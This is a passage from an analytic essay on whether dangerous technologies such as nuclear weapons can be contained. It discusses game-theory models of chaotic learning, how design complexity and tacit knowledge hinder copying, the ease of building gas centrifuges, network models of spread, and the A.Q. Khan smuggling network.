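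States also react to one another. If one state's success raises a neighbour's yearly chance of acquiring the weapon from 1% to 10%, the neighbour's chance of acquiring it within the next ten years rises from just under 10% to 65%. Other reactions lower the odds, such as a stronger ally promising to defend the neighbour or alarmed suppliers ceasing to sell it parts. These reactions don't change the odds of the first success, but they greatly affect how many more follow.

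Having many actors is a good reason to take small probabilities seriously, and it supports the weak claim that someone else will eventually have the technology. The middle claim, that most actors who want it will have it, requires either much higher odds for each state or rivals acquiring it in response to one another, and neither follows from the number of states.

### Learning in complicated games

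A different argument, based on game theory, is that the behaviour of many rivals may never settle into the stable patterns that rules for technology depend on.

Game theorists call a set of strategies a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Children soon find the equilibrium of tic-tac-toe, so the game ends in a draw once both players know it. Chess has about 10⁴⁷ possible positions, and nobody knows its equilibrium. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) asked whether people who learn from experience would find an equilibrium in games with a great many options.

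They simulated two players, Alice and Bob, with 50 possible moves each. A computer drew the payoffs for every combination of moves at random and then kept them fixed. Each player gives every move a score, called its attraction, and updates it each round:

new attraction = (1 − α) × old attraction + the average payoff of that move against the opponent's current mix of moves

The player then picks each move with a probability proportional to e^(β × attraction). α measures how fast the players forget. At α = 0 they give all past rounds equal weight, and at α = 1 only the latest round counts. β measures how strongly they favour moves with high attractions. If a player has two moves with attractions of 1 and 0, they play the better one 73% of the time when β is 1 and more than 99% of the time when β is 5.

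A third number, Γ (gamma), describes how far the players' interests conflict. At Γ = −1, Bob loses whatever Alice wins. At Γ = 0, their payoffs are unrelated, and above zero, the players tend to gain and lose together.

In some games both players settled on fixed strategies. In others their strategies cycled, and in many their behaviour was chaotic: it followed exact rules, but tiny differences at the start grew until it could no longer be predicted. In one chaotic run, players sometimes chose certain moves very often, but there were long periods when the probability of choosing them was as low as 10⁻⁷².

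Play mostly settled down when the players forgot quickly and one's gain was nearly the other's loss, and it was mostly chaotic when they had long memories and unrelated payoffs. The formula suggests why memory matters. If a move keeps earning 1 each round, its attraction builds up to 1/α, so its pull on the player's choice is β/α. Players who forget slowly and strongly favour the best move shift their play sharply, which gives the opponent a reason to shift too. Galla and Farmer compared their settings with values that other researchers had fitted to laboratory experiments. They suggest that real people may well be in or near the chaotic region, although most of those experiments used much simpler games.

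Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model to larger groups. They found three broad kinds of behaviour:

| | High α/β (fast forgetting, weak preference for the best move) | Low α/β (long memory, strong preference) |
|---|---|---|
| Interests partly shared (Γ above 0) | Play settles at one resting point | Play settles at one of several resting points |
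| Interests opposed (Γ below 0) | Play settles at one resting point | Mostly chaos, with some cycles |

Adding players makes it harder for a game to settle at a single resting point. When payoffs are unrelated, a game with *p* players settles this way only if α/β is greater than √((p − 1)e), where e is about 2.718. The threshold is 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 11.5 for fifty. As the number of players grows without limit, the chaotic region expands to include all games in which players' interests are opposed.

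The result for large groups comes from approximate mathematics, because the games quickly become too big to simulate as players are added. Ten players with ten moves each would require a hundred billion random payoffs. Sanders and colleagues simulated at most five players, with four moves each, and those simulations matched the theory noticeably less closely than the two-player ones did. They also note that they studied only one family of learning rules.

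### From chaotic games to failing rules

Dimitri Kusnezov and Wendell Jones applied these results to technology in *Are Some Technologies Beyond Regulatory Regimes?* (2017). Kusnezov worked at the US National Nuclear Security Administration and Jones at Sandia National Laboratories, which develops nuclear weapons. They regard a lasting agreement as a Nash equilibrium that negotiators have discovered, since every party must find it worthwhile to keep its word. They then consider technologies that are becoming cheap and widely available, with hacking as their main example. Such a technology has many players with partly conflicting interests, who remember what worked and prefer to repeat it. In the model, these conditions put the players deep in the chaotic region, where Kusnezov and Jones say negotiators may have no equilibrium to find.

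The physicist and science writer Mark Buchanan brought the argument to a wider audience in a 2017 newspaper column, *How technology may be getting out of control*. He writes that computing, software and gene editing probably fall into the unstable category and will evolve faster than traditional regulation can respond. He therefore thinks it is probably a mistake to copy the methods used for slower and less widely available technologies. He calls such efforts, including proposals to regulate gene editing, "probably doomed". Kusnezov and Jones are more tentative. They say that traditional approaches "may not be suitable", and they hope that small, well-placed interventions could steady a chaotic system, as physicists have done with some physical systems.

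One link in this argument is wrong as stated, because John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may choose their moves at random. Sanders and colleagues say that complicated games typically have many. In the chaotic region these equilibria still exist, but the players fail to reach them. The argument can be partly repaired, since an equilibrium that nobody finds is not much use as a basis for a treaty. But the repaired version depends on whether governments would search for an equilibrium the way the simulated players do.

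The model's results mostly wouldn't apply to negotiations, laws and treaties. Its players choose their moves without conferring and react only to past results, whereas negotiators talk, make conditional offers and inspect each other's facilities. The model also keeps payoffs fixed, while laws and treaties exist largely to change them, through fines, sanctions or access to trade. Kusnezov and Jones consider only one intervention, reducing β, which would make people almost indifferent between their options. They rightly think this would take heavy coercion or remarkable virtue. But a government can fine companies for selling dangerous equipment without making its citizens indifferent about everything else.

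The model also can't show how many actors acquire a technology or how fast, because every player has the full set of moves from the first round to the last. Its chaos consists of players using some moves heavily for a while and then almost abandoning them. That might resemble hackers switching from one method to another, but not a rise in the number of states with the bomb. A failure to reach equilibrium is compatible with a technology spreading to everyone, spreading to hardly anyone, or having a number of holders that rises and falls.

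Unsettled behaviour can also produce a steady overall result. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes a well-known example, the El Farol bar problem, in which people want to go to a bar only if fewer than, say, 60% of the population is there. They never stop revising their guesses about what others will do, yet average attendance converges to the equilibrium level of 60%, though the size of the fluctuations around that average varies a good deal. In Frey and Goldstone's *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning* (2013), groups of people playing a game similar to rock-paper-scissors fell into cycles that were stable and efficient. A regulator who wants to keep total harm below some level may not care whether individuals keep changing their behaviour.

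Classical arms control differs from the model in other ways too. It often involves only two governments, or a handful. A missile silo takes a long time to build and a satellite can photograph it, so each side can usually see a violation and respond before the balance has changed much. Kusnezov and Jones say game theory was useful in the Cold War because there were few nuclear powers, which they attribute to the extraordinarily high cost of becoming one. Having few players doesn't rule out chaos, which Galla and Farmer often found with just two, but slow and visible moves make negotiation easier.

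Hacking tools have none of these advantages, so Buchanan's narrower advice holds up. A treaty that works by counting large objects in a few countries is a poor template for software that thousands of people can write and hide. His claim about speed is weaker. A 2019 Carnegie Endowment commentary doubts that today's technologies emerge so much faster than earlier ones. It accepts that international rules probably can't keep pace, but questions whether they ever did.

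The model, if taken seriously, gives some support to early limits on access. Kusnezov and Jones treat the large number of players as a fact about the technology, but the number depends partly on the cost of joining, which governments can sometimes keep high. More players make stable behaviour harder to reach, so keeping the number small would make later agreements easier. How long a government could do this depends heavily on how hard the technology is to copy.

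## Why complicated technology is hard to copy

A team can be good at every step of copying a machine and still usually fail, if there are many steps and a single mistake ruins the machine. If the team gets each step right 98% of the time, its chance of success is 0.98 raised to the power of the number of steps. That is about 82% for ten steps, but only about 13% for a hundred.

| Interdependent steps | Each right 98% of the time | Each right 99.9% of the time |
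|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 99% |
| 100 | 13% | 90% |
| 1,000 | about 2 in a billion | 37% |

The number of steps matters less than whether the team can check them one at a time. If it can, it simply repeats the few that fail, and a hundred steps take about 102 tries. If it can test only the finished machine, it needs seven or eight complete attempts on average, and a failure gives little hint of which step went wrong. Most real projects fall somewhere in between. (Copying a computer file, such as the weights of an AI model, avoids the problem, because software can confirm that the duplicate is exact.)

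### Copying a design with many interdependent decisions

Economists and management scholars have studied this problem in business, where rivals often fail to match a successful firm even though its methods are public. In *Imitation of complex strategies*, Rivkin (2000) built a model that leaves out the usual obstacles to copying, such as scarce resources or the threat of retaliation, so that any difficulty comes from complexity alone.

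He used the NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman had developed to study evolution. It represents a design as N decisions with two options each. How much each decision contributes to performance depends on the option chosen and on the choices made in K other decisions. For instance, an airline gains more from not serving meals if it also wants its planes back in the air quickly. A computer draws the contributions at random between 0 and 1, and the design's performance is their average.

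If K is 0, the decisions are independent. A firm can try both options for each one, keep the better, and reach the best design after N comparisons. With higher K, this method can fail. Suppose there are three decisions with options A and B, the design AAA scores 60, BBB scores 90, and every mixture scores below 50. A firm that starts from AAA and changes one decision at a time will find that every change lowers the score, so it stops at 60. A design that no single change can improve is called a local peak. When every decision depends on all the others, a design with 10 decisions has about 93 local peaks on average, and one with 20 has about 50,000.

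Trying every combination also becomes impractical, since twenty yes-or-no decisions allow about a million designs and a hundred allow about 10³⁰. Rivkin points out that finding the best design is an NP-complete problem, one of a class for which no one has found a method that solves every large case quickly. Here design complexity does lead to computational complexity, because the search gets harder as the decisions depend more on one another.

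A rival can also copy the winning design instead of searching for its own, but then small mistakes can lower the score sharply. One wrong decision changes its own contribution and, on average, those of K others. If a design has ten decisions and a score of 0.8, and the changed contributions are new random draws averaging 0.5, one mistake lowers the score to about 0.77 when K is 0. The score falls to about 0.65 when K is 4, and to 0.5 when K is 9, which is what a design picked at random would get.

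The intractability result concerns finding the best possible design, but a government that wants a weapon only needs one that works. The original inventor faced the same intractable search and still found a design that was good enough. The penalty for copying errors is more relevant to weapons, although it also depends on the copier being unable to notice and correct its mistakes.

### Who has the best chance of copying

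A firm that opens a second factory is also copying, but it can ask the people who built the first one. Rivkin (2001), in *Reproducing knowledge*, compares this replication with imitation by a rival. Both firms can copy simple strategies easily and find very intricate ones equally hard. At moderate complexity, the original firm has an advantage if it has better information than the rival, because it makes fewer errors at the start and can find and fix those it makes.

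Sorenson, Rivkin and Fleming (2006), in *Complexity, networks and knowledge flow*, looked for the same pattern in patents. They estimated how interdependent an invention's parts were from how readily earlier inventors had combined parts of those kinds with others. They then compared how often later patents cited the invention when their inventors were close to its source and when they were not. Closeness meant having links through past collaborators, working for the same firm or living nearby. On all three measures, closeness gave the greatest advantage for inventions of moderate complexity.

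Citations are a rough measure, since inventors can cite inventions they could never have built, and patent examiners add many citations themselves. Still, the result suggests that controls on contact between experts could be useful for moderately complicated technology, where help from a few people who have done the work before could determine whether a team succeeds. A team can build a simple device without expert help, and may fail to build a sufficiently complicated one even with good advice.

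### Why complicated designs improve slowly

Complexity can also keep a technology expensive. The cost of many products falls by roughly the same percentage each time the total number produced doubles. A typical drop is 20%, so the 200th item costs 80% as much as the 100th. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) tries to explain why some technologies improve faster than others.

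Their model breaks a technology into components, which can be parts or steps in production. Moving a box across a room might be one component, and replacing a forklift with a conveyor belt would change its cost. Each attempt at improvement works as follows:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find all the components that a change to it would affect, including itself. Call their number *d*.
3. Draw new costs for all of them at random.
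4. Keep the change if their combined cost has fallen, and otherwise discard it.

Progress slows as costs fall because a random change becomes less likely to be an improvement. It slows much more when components affect one another. Suppose costs can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and each component's cost has fallen to 0.1. If a component affects only itself, a random change has a 10% chance of lowering its cost. If two components must change together, the chance that their new total is below 0.2 is only 2%. With three, the chance of an improvement is under 0.5%.

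In the long run, this gives a simple formula for the cost after *t* attempts:

cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd*))

Here γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to improve a single component, and d* is the design complexity. If every component affects the same number of components, d* equals that number, *d*. The table shows the effect when γ is 1.

| Design complexity d* | Cost after doubling the number of attempts | Attempts needed to halve the cost |
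|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% of its earlier level | 2 times as many |
| 2 | 71% | 4 times as many |
| 3 | 79% | 8 times as many |
| 10 | 93% | 1,024 times as many |

The total number of components doesn't appear in the formula, so a machine with thousands of independent parts can eventually improve as fast as one with ten, though it may take longer to reach that rate.

In most real designs, some components have more connections than others, which can create bottlenecks. A component may improve through a change to itself or to any other component that affects it, and the change that disturbs the fewest components is the most likely to succeed. For each component, McNerney and colleagues count how many components that change would disturb. The highest count, d*, belongs to the component that limits how fast the whole technology improves. If only one component has that count, the technology's cost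 stays flat for long periods and then drops suddenly, but if several do, improvement is steadier.

McNerney and colleagues present the link between design complexity and the rate of improvement as an untested prediction. It is hard to test because nobody can easily measure γ separately. They also acknowledge that a competent engineer should do better than random trial and error. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticises this family of models for ignoring the exchange between science and technology, which could let an engineer avoid many failed attempts.

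Even if the formula is right, slow improvement can both hinder and help a technology's spread. It keeps the technology expensive, so poorer actors wait longer for it. But the leaders also improve slowly, so followers have less to catch up on. Engineers can also redesign a technology so that its parts affect each other less, which may make it easier both to improve and to copy.

### Battleships and stealth fighters

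In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that military technology has become so much more complex that imitation no longer saves much time or money, despite globalisation and cyber espionage. Many scholars of international relations have assumed instead that latecomers have an easier time than pioneers because they can use other countries' research without paying for it, which economists call the "advantage of backwardness".

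Andrea and Mauro Gilli compare Germany before the First World War with China a century later. Germany built a battleship comparable to the British *Dreadnought*, whose heavy guns had made older ships obsolete, while China was struggling to make jet fighters that could rival American ones. In an interview titled *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady 2019), they say that complexity has greatly reduced the value of industrial espionage and of taking apart rivals' equipment to see how it works. They add in *War on the Rocks* that extremely minor imperfections can make a whole aircraft fail or expose it to enemy countermeasures. On this account, a stealth fighter resembles the machine with a thousand steps, where even 99.9% accuracy is too low.

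Two cases are too few to establish a trend over a century, and the countries differed in more than the complexity of the technology they were copying. Imperial Germany was already one of the world's leading industrial powers, while China started from well behind. China has also brought a second type of stealth fighter into service since 2019, which shows continued progress but doesn't establish whether the aircraft match their American rivals.

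The political scientist Robert Farley raised a different objection, which Gilli and Gilli discuss in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). China may be behind the United States in stealth technology, but it is ahead of everyone else. Whether it has failed depends on the opponent, because a fighter that loses to the best American aircraft could still be decisive against a smaller neighbour.

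This limits how far the argument applies to dangerous technologies in general. Fighters compete directly, so a copy that is ten years out of date may be worth little against a current one. But a nuclear weapon from 1945 would still destroy a city, so a government that wants its first bomb only has to match what was possible then.

### Skills missing from the blueprints

Nuclear weapons are still hard to build, perhaps partly because the work requires tacit knowledge. The best-known argument for this is a 1995 article by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They compare tacit knowledge to knowing how to ride a bicycle, which children learn by falling off rather than by reading instructions.

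The physicists who built the first atomic bomb underestimated the engineering it would require. MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, recount that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems.

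Copying the result was also hard. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American bomb. The Soviet team decided to copy it because they knew it worked. Yuli Khariton, who led the design centre, asked for 70 people but turned out to need many times that number. He later said that his scientists had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the original.

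Britain had the advantage of closeness that Sorenson and colleagues describe, since more than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They wrote a manual from memory that they hoped would save them most of the work. The first plans, from 1944, were for fewer than 400 staff across reactors and weapons. By early 1952 there were more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them on weapons. The work took five years and produced a design that differed significantly from the one they had set out to copy.

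These durations are weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than they look, because both countries also had to produce their own fissile material. For the Soviet Union, that meant building an industry in a country devastated by war. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that nobody can tell how long the design work would have taken if the material had been available from the start.

A better test might be a team that had the material and lacked only the experience. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, could draw on the national stock, and its first two tests, in 1953, both failed. But it had decided not to copy Los Alamos's designs, so its failures show the difficulty of inventing a better bomb more than the difficulty of making an old one. The first tests of all the foreign programmes seem to have succeeded, which MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge as evidence against a strong version of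 their view.

They also interviewed nearly fifty current or retired staff of weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that even the best computer programs could not replace judgement, which people acquired by working alongside experienced colleagues and taking part in tests. The designers had a motive to say so, because many opposed a ban on testing. However, neither the minority who favoured a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists denied the role of tacit knowledge.

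Tacit knowledge seems to matter less once a country has its first bomb. Four countries are known to have followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, and three of them made the transition faster than the Americans had.

### Could the bomb be uninvented?

If some of the necessary skill exists only in people, it can be lost when they die. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore challenge the belief that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons. They imagine that design and production stop for perhaps two generations. Textbooks and drawings would survive, but a new team would have to relearn the lost skills by trial and error, much as modern archaeologists have taught themselves to make stone tools.

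"Uninvention" is a strong word for what MacKenzie and Spinardi describe, which is a longer delay between deciding to build a bomb and having one. The new team would know that a bomb was possible, which the first team did not, and that knowledge alone would justify a large effort. It would also know which approaches had worked. Civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons work would preserve some of the relevant skills, and they concede that a crude weapon might need fewer of them. The delay could still be valuable to a disarmed world, because it would give other governments time to notice and respond.

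The halt would also have to be worldwide, since any country that kept designing weapons would keep the skill. Uninvention is therefore a possible benefit of disarmament rather than a way to bring it about. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) approaches uninvention this way. It treats a weapons programme as a large system of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs, and considers how governments could dismantle that system so that it would be hard to rebuild.

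### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s the US government tested how much inexperience would hinder the design of a nuclear bomb. More countries were acquiring the bomb, and the test was called the Nth Country Experiment after the question of which country would be the next, or "Nth", to do so. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, Livermore chose three young physicists because they knew so little about nuclear weapons. They had to use only unclassified sources to produce "a credible weapon design" that would give a small country real influence abroad.

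They completed a design on paper in less than three years, with never more than two people working on it at a time. The laboratory's experts judged that it would probably have worked. This is strong evidence that secrecy about the basic design was not much of a barrier even then, and it is also evidence against any claim that design requires an apprenticeship under experienced bomb-makers.

But the physicists did not have to build anything. When they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and Livermore's specialists told them what the result would have been. They therefore skipped the work where tacit knowledge should matter most, such as making parts to the required precision and finding out why a test had failed. The experiment also left out obtaining fissile material, funding and hiding a programme, and managing its staff. In terms of Montgomery's four stages, it covered diffusion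 but little of adoption.

The three physicists' result is therefore easier to reconcile with the Soviet and British experience than it first appears. Khariton's team started with more than the physicists had, a description of a bomb that was about to work, and still needed years of practical effort. Knowing what to build was a small part of the task in both cases.

### Centrifuges and small national teams

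If design is manageable, the main obstacle is fissile material. The strongest evidence against relying on complexity comes from how countries have learned to produce that material. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly all states could build the basic gas centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls could cover.

Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had advised the State Department, studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he found 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with only minimal technical and human resources, which many or most developing countries could now assemble. He told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that technology was once a real barrier, but that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s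 and 1980s.

Uranium enrichment plants can now be far smaller than the early ones. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's comparison of an early plant, which used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, with a small centrifuge plant that would fit in a school cafeteria. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build the centrifuge plant, which would produce enough uranium for one bomb a year. Kemp put its cost at as little as $20 million in 2014.

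His explanation is that the technology stayed the same while countries caught up with it. The machine tools and engineering knowledge that were state of the art in the 1950s became ordinary. Both studies can be right because Gilli and Gilli describe the opposite situation, in which the leaders keep raising the standard.

The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* recounts an early warning to American officials. A contractor for the Atomic Energy Commission found that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly develop a centrifuge plant for weapons, but would need help from others with more experience to do it quickly.

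Two of the countries that caused most concern, Pakistan and Iraq, did not develop centrifuges unaided. Pakistan relied on stolen European designs. Iraq began a secret centrifuge programme in the summer of 1987 and floundered at first, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. Several disaffected German engineers then helped it build a modified version of an old design from Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. Iraq tested the machine just before the war of January 1991, about three and a half years after the programme started, but it still had no plant that could supply a bomb.

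Kemp accepts that a state still has to know how to run a research and development programme. He thinks Libya's own political and bureaucratic institutions held it back, even though it had bought centrifuge parts, and that the same may be true of Iraq. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, likewise lists institutions able to manage a large construction project among the requirements for a bomb, along with physicists and fissile material. Kemp also concedes to his opponents that technology controls can make a badly run programme worse. Controls may therefore stop or greatly delay an incompetent state even if they cannot stop a competent one.

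Kemp's sample probably makes success look easier than it is, because it includes only countries that started a centrifuge programme, and governments that expected to fail may never have started one. Developing a centrifuge also falls short of producing a weapon. Italy and Sweden, both on Kemp's list, mastered the technology but never built a bomb.

He concludes that governments cannot rely on controlling technology and should pay more attention to why states want weapons. The advice about motives seems sound whether or not he is right about controls. There is strong evidence that export controls alone won't indefinitely keep a capable, determined government from enriching uranium. There is much weaker evidence on whether controls change how long that takes, or how many governments decide it is worth the effort.

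### When a simpler version is enough

A simpler method can make a complicated one unnecessary. A country that could never have built the huge enrichment plants of the 1940s does not need them, because the centrifuge, a smaller and cheaper machine, produces the same material. In the opening example, cutting the number of interdependent steps from 100 to 20 raises the chance of success from 13% to about 67%, with no improvement in skill.

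Building a simpler version of a weapon works only if that version is good enough for what its owner wants. That is likely when the harm depends on crossing a fixed threshold, but unlikely when the weapon has to beat a rival's latest model. An owner who will accept an unreliable weapon can also skip much of the testing and refinement that a professional military would insist on.

States have often wanted more than a basic bomb. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, every well-documented programme since 1945 treated its first bomb as a step towards a more advanced arsenal. Iraq probably wanted a weapon small enough for a missile, which made its task considerably harder, and some observers thought its programme was overdesigned for a country that needed only a crude bomb. South Africa took some short cuts and did build weapons. Complexity therefore protects best against those with ambitious aims,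 and may be less of an obstacle to a less demanding government or a terrorist group.

How much smaller is uncertain. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a small group with fissile material could make a crude weapon using ordinary equipment. Teller dismissed the idea as a myth. Taylor later co-wrote a more cautious analysis, which still described this as possible but put more emphasis on the knowledge and skill the group would need.

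A simple version of a technology can also be a step towards a complicated one. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* describes a simulation by Brian Arthur and Wolfgang Polak in which complicated electronic circuits emerged only after circuits of intermediate complexity. Similarly, a country that begins with an old centrifuge gains experience that it can use on a better one, so advanced technology may become easier to copy once a country has a simple version.

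Anyone who relies on complexity to limit a technology should therefore consider the easiest version that would do serious harm and what that version requires. A crude bomb needs less engineering than an advanced one, but it still needs fissile material. If basic centrifuges can produce that material, restricting parts for the most advanced centrifuges will do little to stop a first bomb.

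## Supply networks and the reactions they provoke

A government that cannot develop a centrifuge may still be able to buy one. If suppliers sell designs and parts to anyone who asks, a weapon could spread to countries that would never have built it alone, much as a disease spreads to people who have never met its first carrier. Research on epidemics shows that a few well-connected members of a network can sustain an infection that would otherwise die out, and that removing them can stop it.

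### How hubs make spread easier

In *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks* (2001), the physicists Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied a model in which every member of a network is either healthy or infected. In each round, a healthy member with an infected neighbour has some chance of catching the infection. An infected member has some chance of recovering, after which it can catch the infection again. The spreading rate, λ (lambda), is the chance of infection divided by the chance of recovery. If the chance of infection is 5% and the chance of recovery is 50%, λ is 0.1.

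When all members have about the same number of links, the infection persists only if λ is above 1 divided by that number. With four links each, the threshold is 0.25. When some members have many more links than others, the formula becomes:

threshold = average number of links ÷ average of the squared number of links

Squaring gives a lot of weight to hubs, the members with far more links than most. A hub is more likely to catch the infection and can then pass it to more neighbours.

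In a network of 1,000 members where 990 have 2 links each and 10 have 200 each, the average number of links is 3.98. The average of the squared number of links is about 404, so the threshold is about 0.01. That is roughly 25 times lower than in a network where everyone has four links, although the total number of links is almost the same.

The best-known result concerns scale-free networks, in which the share of members with *k* links falls as a power of *k*, slowly enough that very large hubs are fairly common. *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* reports that such networks have no threshold if they are infinitely large, so even a very weak infection can persist. Real networks are finite, and *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) describes their threshold as very small rather than zero. The threshold falls slowly as a network grows, and in the standard example it only halves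 between a thousand members and a million.

Researchers disagree about how common scale-free networks are. *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018) found the strongest evidence of the pattern in only 4% of the many real networks it tested. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues reply in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done* (2018) that such tests require real data to follow the power law too exactly, and that scale-free networks are not so rare. The dispute matters little for supply networks, because the formula works for any distribution of links. The 1,000-member network above is not scale-free, but its ten hubs still bring the threshold close to zero.

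### Removing the hubs

In *Immunization of complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani compared two ways of protecting a network. Protecting members at random lowers the spreading rate in proportion to the share protected. If λ is 0.1 in the network of 1,000, random protection has to cover about 90% of the members to bring the rate below the threshold. Protecting only the ten hubs, 1% of the network, raises the threshold from about 0.01 to about 0.67, so an infection with a λ of 0.1 dies out.

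The threshold rises so far because about half of the ordinary members' links led to hubs. Without the hubs, ordinary members have about one working link each and can reach, on average, only about two others, directly or indirectly. Even an infection from which nobody recovers would therefore not spread far. That case matters for technology because an organisation that has a set of blueprints seldom loses it.

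Simulations gave similar results. In a network where everyone had about six links, the infection died out once roughly 39% of members were immune, regardless of which ones. In a network dominated by hubs, protecting members at random did not end the infection even when a very large share were protected, but protecting the best-connected 16% did. On a map of part of the Internet with 6,313 nodes, protecting a random quarter of the nodes cut the infection by less than half, while protecting a much smaller number of hubs ended it.

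Protecting hubs requires identifying them, and *Percolation on complex networks* (2021) notes that this takes information about the whole network, which is often impractical to collect. Someone must also have the authority to act, and Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani could not say how an organisation with that authority over the Internet would operate.

A weapons programme also differs from an infection. People catch a disease without deciding to, while a smuggler chooses customers, who still need years of work after buying. A competitor can also replace a smuggler, which the model does not allow for. But each customer is someone who might talk, and each shipment gives the police a chance to notice something.

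### The A.Q. Khan network

The closest nuclear example of a network with a hub is the black market run by the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan. In the 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, the European enrichment company, and took centrifuge plans back to Pakistan. He later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Montgomery chose this network as a case where spreading technology should have had an excellent chance of producing more nuclear weapons, but he found that the effort went badly almost from the start. Khan stole a design that Urenco had already abandoned. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and they left out the designers' reasons for choosing particular materials, dimensions or tolerances.

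The design was also difficult. A simple centrifuge has a single short rotor that stays below the speed at which it starts to vibrate violently. Khan's plans showed several rotors joined by flexible bellows, and this assembly had to pass safely through that speed. Pakistan had been planning a single-rotor machine, so switching to Khan's design meant changing all its other plans for enrichment, which caused further delay. Pakistan also couldn't make many of the parts, so Khan built a network of foreign suppliers, and he later used such a network to supply his customers.

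| Country | What it obtained | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Khan's stolen plans and foreign parts | Enriched uranium and built a bomb, after about six years of work on the centrifuge design |
| Iran | The same difficult early design | Recognised that the design was poor, but could not test a centrifuge based on a new one until 2009 |
| Libya | The same difficult early design, with parts | Never had a functioning weapons programme, and gave up the attempt |
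| North Korea | A better, second-generation Pakistani design | Made the parts at home, probably by 2009 |

Khan himself said that the Iranians and Libyans lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and know-how. Some of the parts on offer were used or broken. Libya's government may also have wanted the programme partly as a bargaining chip, which would have given it less reason to overcome these difficulties.

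The customers' machines used the same parts, so investigators who knew what one country had ordered knew what to look for elsewhere. By 2000 American and British intelligence agencies knew that Khan was shipping technology to Libya. By 2003 they had infiltrated the network thoroughly enough to track centrifuge parts from the factory to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, and have it stopped on its way to Libya. According to a thesis that Montgomery cites, the agencies let the network continue until it seemed dangerous and then shut it down.

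The discovery exposed parts of Pakistan's programme as well as its customers' plans. Governments tightened export controls, and knowledge of the machines later helped saboteurs damage Iran's uranium production, most famously with the Stuxnet computer virus. Libya's programme amounted to so little that it was easy to give up in a deal.

### Did the network speed up proliferation?

Montgomery concludes that the plans and parts Khan supplied slowed down the programmes that received them. The usual view, which Montgomery attributes to the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, is that Khan made it easier to get the bomb. It seems reasonable to expect a state with plans and parts to finish sooner than one starting from nothing. Kroenig's 2010 book *Exporting the Bomb* is about states that help others with sensitive nuclear technology. Such transfers took place at least fourteen times between 1958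 and 2002.

Montgomery's best figure comes from Kemp, who estimates that Pakistan needed six years to complete its centrifuge design, while countries that developed simple centrifuges themselves took two years on average. If Pakistan would otherwise have matched that average, the stolen plans delayed it by four years. But Montgomery also says that competition between Pakistan's uranium and plutonium programmes was harmful and that hardly anyone supervised Khan. Bad management may have caused some of the delay, and it would have slowed a simpler project too.

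The comparison is harder to make for the customers. Libya achieved very little with help, so it probably would have achieved even less without it. Its failure shows that buying centrifuge parts isn't enough, but it doesn't show that buying them slowed Libya down. The poor design delayed Iran if it would otherwise have developed a simple centrifuge, but saved it time if it would otherwise have started much later.

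Of Khan's customers, North Korea fits Montgomery's argument least well. It chose the better design and quickly learned to make the parts. Montgomery points out that its first bomb, tested in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan did not materially bring that test forward. But he accepts that the centrifuges have probably increased the number of weapons North Korea can make. Whether the network did harm therefore depends partly on whether one counts new nuclear states or weapons.

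Comparing states that received help with states that didn't would not easily settle the dispute. Montgomery observes that the states that ask for help are often those least able to use it, which would make assistance look less useful than it is. But they may also want the bomb more than other states do, which would have the opposite effect.

I think Montgomery is persuasive that the network did far less for its customers than the phrase "Nuclear Wal-Mart" suggests.

 

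Much of the slowdown that Montgomery describes came from intelligence work, export controls and sabotage, so the case is also evidence that such measures can work. It does not show that governments can safely ignore the sale of dangerous technology. The agencies also took a risk by letting the network run, because shutting down a hub prevents further sales but does not recover what it has already sold. North Korea went on to build its centrifuges after 2003.

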